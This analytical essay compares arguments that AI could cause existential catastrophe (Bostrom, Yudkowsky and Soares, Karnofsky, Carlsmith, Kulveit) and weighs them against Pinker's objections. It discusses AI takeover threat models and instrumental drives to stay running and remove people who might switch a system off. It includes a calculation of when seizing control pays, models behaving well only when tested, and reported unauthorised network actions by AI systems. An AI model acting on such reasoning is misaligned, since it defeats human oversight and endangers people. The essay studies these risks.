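Pinker listed "existential threat" alongside superintelligence, AGI and foom, as if anyone who rejected the others could reject it too. An existential catastrophe, in the usual sense, kills everyone or permanently ends people's control over the future. At least four arguments conclude that AI could cause one, but they depend on very different kinds of machines, and only the first depends on a superintelligence.

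### One machine that nobody can stop

The best-known argument is Bostrom's. Betz (2017) maps its main premises in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. With Bostrom's step about rivals added, the argument is as follows.

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence. (Needs superintelligence.)
2. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world, before any rival can stop it. (Needs a single dominant system.)
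3. Its goals could be almost anything, because intelligence does not determine what an agent wants.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to collect resources and remove threats, and people may be both.
5. So extinction is a plausible outcome unless its makers deliberately prevent it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine with such a lead could form a "singleton", a world order with one effective decision-maker at the top. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. But according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the restraints on people in that position would not apply to an AI. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued its second billion as much as its first would take the bet if the odds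 were slightly better than even.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter of the book, reports that a patient, unified agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the reachable universe with only human intelligence, or with great skill in a few narrow areas. The machine would therefore need superintelligence mainly to get rid of its opponents. The premise is also stronger than a catastrophe requires, since an AI could destroy civilisation and itself while trying to take over, without ever gaining control.

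Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI with him, give a starker version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody can choose what an AI ends up wanting, because developers grow it by training rather than design it piece by piece. They think a mind far better than ours at predicting and steering events would get what it wanted, and that this probably wouldn't include keeping people alive. Like Bostrom's version, this one requires superintelligence, but it doesn't require a single system. Ten superintelligences that didn't care about people might fight or bargain with one another, and people could lose either way.

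In *The Problem*, MIRI expects strong AIs to "fall well outside the human capability range" and not to stay for long near the level of the best scientists. A commenter on the essay objects that the argument depends heavily on this. If AIs about as good as people at programming, research and computer security exist for several years before a superintelligence does, people could use them to study later systems and defend against them, provided the earlier ones were trustworthy.

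### Many machines of ordinary ability

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a takeover might not need superintelligence.

1. Companies build AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. (Needs human-level AGI.)
2. The computers that trained it can run an enormous number of copies.
3. Enough of the copies work together to take control from people. (Needs common aims, but not a single machine.)
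4. A population of that size, with human skills, could defeat humanity.

On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves AI's motive for other posts, so this one supports only the claim that AI could win such a conflict. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) describe the danger as a "population explosion" of human-level systems.

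*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* summarises his estimate as up to hundreds of millions of copies running for a year. A number of that size follows if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 320 million years, or about 320 million copies for one year.

The number of copies is much smaller for the earlier example of a language model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the computation used for training could instead produce 45 trillion tokens. At ten tokens a second, that is enough to run about 140,000 copies for a year. This is comparable to the workforce of a large firm and too few to rival humanity, though a company could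 run more copies by buying more chips. The analysis describes an AI takeover as plausible but expresses doubt that it depends on such large numbers of copies.

It is also unclear whether a million copies of an AI are many systems or one. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. If all the copies acted together, they would be a single agent in Bostrom's sense, however many computers they ran on. But identical minds don't always cooperate. Two people who both want the last seat on a train have the same desire and compete because of it. Copies that work for competing companies could conflict in a similar way.

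### A few dangerous skills

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoids the word "AGI" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He instead describes systems that outdo the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they have "strategic awareness", which means that their plans realistically account for what they could gain from having power over people. He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

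| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to make systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to make ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
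| This will grow until people have permanently lost nearly all power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The product is sensitive to the inputs, and would be about 12% if both 40% figures were 60%.

Carlsmith does not mention AGI, superintelligence or a single system in any of the premises, and allows for the combined effect of many systems. However, the fifth premise may still require generality, either in one system with many abilities or in several systems that combine theirs. A system that is very good at hacking could do a trillion dollars of damage, but keeping billions of people out of power permanently would also take supplies, energy, repairs and defence.

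Pinker distrusts such numbers. In a passage reproduced in Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, he writes that a small probability for an unprecedented event is essentially "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Torres replies that an informal survey of experts gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. The experts' estimates were subjective too, so they don't answer Pinker's objection. But his objection applies equally to anyone who is confident that the probability is tiny.

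### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and his colleagues make an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) in which no AI has to rebel.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI gradually becomes a better or cheaper substitute in these roles. (Needs broad ability across many systems, but not in any one of them.)
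3. Competition favours companies and governments that make the substitution.
4. The less these institutions need people, the less they respond to what people want, and a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others.
5. Eventually people lose so much influence that they cannot get it back.

A government funded by oil shows how this might work, because it can ignore taxpayers in a way that other governments can't. If most revenue came from taxes on automated companies, many more governments might be in that position. Citizens would still have votes and might own shares in the companies, so the outcome isn't inevitable. The argument depends on whether these rights would survive once citizens had little else to bargain with.

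Pinker had already given a reason to think they would. In his chapter on Wiener, he argues that differences in political freedom come almost entirely from norms and institutions rather than technology. Europeans burned heretics and guillotined philosophers when they still wrote with quills. Modern democracies could put cameras in every bar and bedroom, but they lack the will and the means to impose this on people who are used to saying what they want.

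Kulveit's argument applies to "the means". A secret police force has traditionally needed many informers and officers, some of whom might refuse an order. Software could watch the cameras without them. Pinker's historical evidence comes from societies whose rulers needed people's cooperation, so it is weaker when applied to societies whose rulers might not need it.

### How far Pinker's objections reach

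Pinker has a practical objection as well as his conceptual one. He says an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated, because it would need them to build its processors, power supply and robots. The table shows how both objections apply to the four arguments.

| Argument | If general intelligence is impossible | If AI can do nothing without people's help |
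|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | The first premise fails, unless a few superhuman skills are enough to take over | The takeover stalls, unless the AI can pay, persuade or deceive people |
| Karnofsky | No single model can fill every role, but teams of specialised ones might | Companies would already have given the copies work and access |
| Carlsmith | Little changes before the fifth premise | Companies would have put the systems to use for profit |
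| Kulveit and colleagues | Little changes, because separate programs can replace separate groups of workers | Nothing changes, because the argument predicts that people will help |

Pinker's conceptual objection is therefore strongest against the argument that requires the most intelligent AI. He shares the starting point of Kulveit's argument, since his own list of real dangers begins with mass unemployment. In his essay for Aaronson, Pinker proposes separate remedies for these dangers, which would be sensible if the dangers were independent, but Kulveit and his colleagues think that losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture make one another worse.

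### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker questions why a superintelligence, even if somebody built one, would want to take over the world. In the extract in Popular Science, he compares this fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that people combine reasoning with a desire to dominate rivals because they evolved through competition. Engineers could just as easily build a machine like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry people.

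In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He also warns against projecting human desires onto machines, using an example from Yudkowsky, who mocked old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive.

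Bostrom argues that the danger comes from instrumental goals, which are useful for nearly any purpose. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have no lust for power, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, and people who might switch it off would be an obstacle. Pinker told Aaronson not to imagine a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* gave the same reply as Bostrom, and they were right that Pinker's objection misses Bostrom's argument.

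The argument has limits of its own, though. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of finishing its job if it behaves. If it seized control of its surroundings, the chance would rise to 99%, but if the attempt failed, people would switch it off. Seizing control is worthwhile only if the attempt has a probability p of success such that

0.99 × p > 0.90,

so p must be more than about 91%. Now suppose that the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can expect to make a million by behaving or a trillion by taking over. An attempt is then worthwhile if it has more than one chance in a million of succeeding. The danger depends heavily on whether the goal has a natural limit and on how likely the AI is to win.

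Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead to endless expansion. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources forever to check that it had made 32. But he adds that this holds only if the machine can acquire the extra resources without losing anything it values, and fighting humanity would normally involve some loss. He also says that other powerful agents complicate his conclusions in ways nobody fully understands. His case for unlimited expansion is therefore clearest for a single system with no serious rivals, which is the kind of system Pinker doubts anyone will build.

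Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs to explain what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the leading accounts supports the frightening conclusion. One difficulty is that an action can make success more likely without being a good choice. Buying a lottery ticket slightly improves someone's chance of paying the rent, but going to work improves it far more. Similarly, an AI may have some reason to seek power and much better reasons to do something else.

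### Clever machines and foolish engineers

Pinker also claims that stories about badly chosen goals are self-refuting. In these stories, an AI told to make paperclips turns people into paperclips, or one told to make everyone happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He says the engineers would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and grasping a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, so no engineer could forget to add them.

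Pinker's point about the AI conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A tax lawyer may understand what Parliament intended and still look for a loophole, because understanding an aim doesn't mean sharing it. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, as he says, a very intelligent machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and pursue something else. Its intelligence would help it balance only the goals it already had.

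In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Morari avoids this inconsistency by arguing that ethical understanding is part of intelligence, so a paperclip maximiser is a logical contradiction. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine with that skill and no ethics would be just as dangerous even if it were not called intelligent.

Pinker's argument about engineers is stronger. Companies do test and correct their products, and nobody sensible would give an AI one goal and unlimited power. But tests might not reveal the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every test. The threat Yudkowsky and Soares describe also doesn't require a foolish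 instruction, because the engineers ask for the right thing and training still produces a machine with a different goal.

### Torres against Pinker

The most detailed attack on Pinker's treatment of existential threats came from Torres, who later joined Gebru in criticising the pursuit of AGI. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, Torres (2019) argues that the relevant chapter of *Enlightenment Now* quotes people out of context and attacks positions that nobody holds. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) agreed, calling the chapter "jam-packed with bad scholarship".

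Torres's clearest example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Pinker listed among the experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI poses an existential threat. Russell is one of the best-known people warning about that threat, and he told Torres that Pinker's description was incorrect. Torres also objects to the word "Robopocalypse", because serious researchers worry about losing control of powerful software, not about a robot uprising. Pinker claimed that he knew of no projects to build AGI, but Torres counts at least 45, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches.

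The biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's answer on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Pinker points out that in the article in question, Russell also wrote that there were "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. Pinker thinks Russell and others imagine an outlandish machine without safeguards and then announce that it needs them. He says even his food processor has a safety guard. He also thinks a machine with only one goal would be artificial but not at all intelligent. He adds that Torres mostly appeals to the authority of people who share Torres's view.

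Torres is right about Russell. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but about building bridges. An engineer who believes people can build safe bridges doesn't doubt that bridges can collapse. Russell meant that safety should be part of ordinary AI research, which is a reason to work on the danger.

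Pinker can fairly complain in return that the article spends much of its length on misused quotations and, on AI, mostly reports that experts disagree with him. It doesn't explain instrumental goals, which would have answered his question about motivation. Pinker's own appeal to authority has also become weaker. He said that most AI researchers dismissed the threat, but in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

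### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Pinker wrote in 2018 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In 2026, evaluators and AI companies reported that AI systems, some of them acting in groups, had entered real computer networks and taken unauthorised actions on them. There was no agreement on whether these systems were AGI, but to take such actions a system needs only certain skills, some ability to plan, and access.

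The reports weaken the comparison of AI to a brain in a vat, because an AI that can use a computer can reach other computers without a body or their owners' permission. But people had built the systems, connected them to computers and paid for the electricity, so the incidents don't show that AI could manage without people. Groups of systems also matter to Karnofsky's argument, because his third premise requires copies to work together.

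They also do not show that the systems had power as a goal. A system may break a rule simply because doing so helps with its task. This is the kind of instrumental behaviour Bostrom predicted, but on a small scale and for a limited purpose.

The gap between these incidents and extinction is very large. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion in damage, which is over 100,000 times the cost of a $10 million intrusion, and the fifth requires humanity's permanent loss of power. Entering a network is also much easier than running the mines, factories and power stations that computers depend on. The record may understate how often systems break the rules, because people can report only what they notice. But even a complete record of intrusions would be poor evidence about an event that requires so many further steps.

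### What the warnings ask people to recognise

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. In effect, they took Pinker's 2018 advice, "Don't build one," about a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer".

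The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and vague in the same places. It also leaves open whether the AI must outperform each person separately or all of humanity working together. A machine could design chips better than any individual designer and still do worse than a company that employs ten thousand of them.

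People can support the statement without settling these questions, just as they can oppose torture before lawyers agree on a definition. Enforcing a prohibition is harder. A law against human cloning can forbid a recognisable act, such as implanting a cloned embryo, before a cloned child exists. Nobody can be sure whether a model outperforms everyone until its developers have trained and tested it, and if it does, they have already broken the law. Legislators would have to forbid an earlier step, such as training above a certain scale, which would have the drawbacks of any threshold based on computing power.

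The statement's concerns range from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to extinction. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, the first two could happen without anyone building a superintelligence, so even a prohibition that worked perfectly would not prevent them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It treats loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. This wording requires neither a single system nor a superintelligence. Bengio and his colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision.

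Researchers can measure those skills one at a time without knowing when a system becomes an AGI, but they need to say how large a loss of control they mean. The computer worm Conficker began spreading in 2008, infected millions of machines and remained on some of them for years. Nobody controlled all the copies or had a practical way to remove every one, yet the worm had no general intelligence and never threatened humanity's survival.
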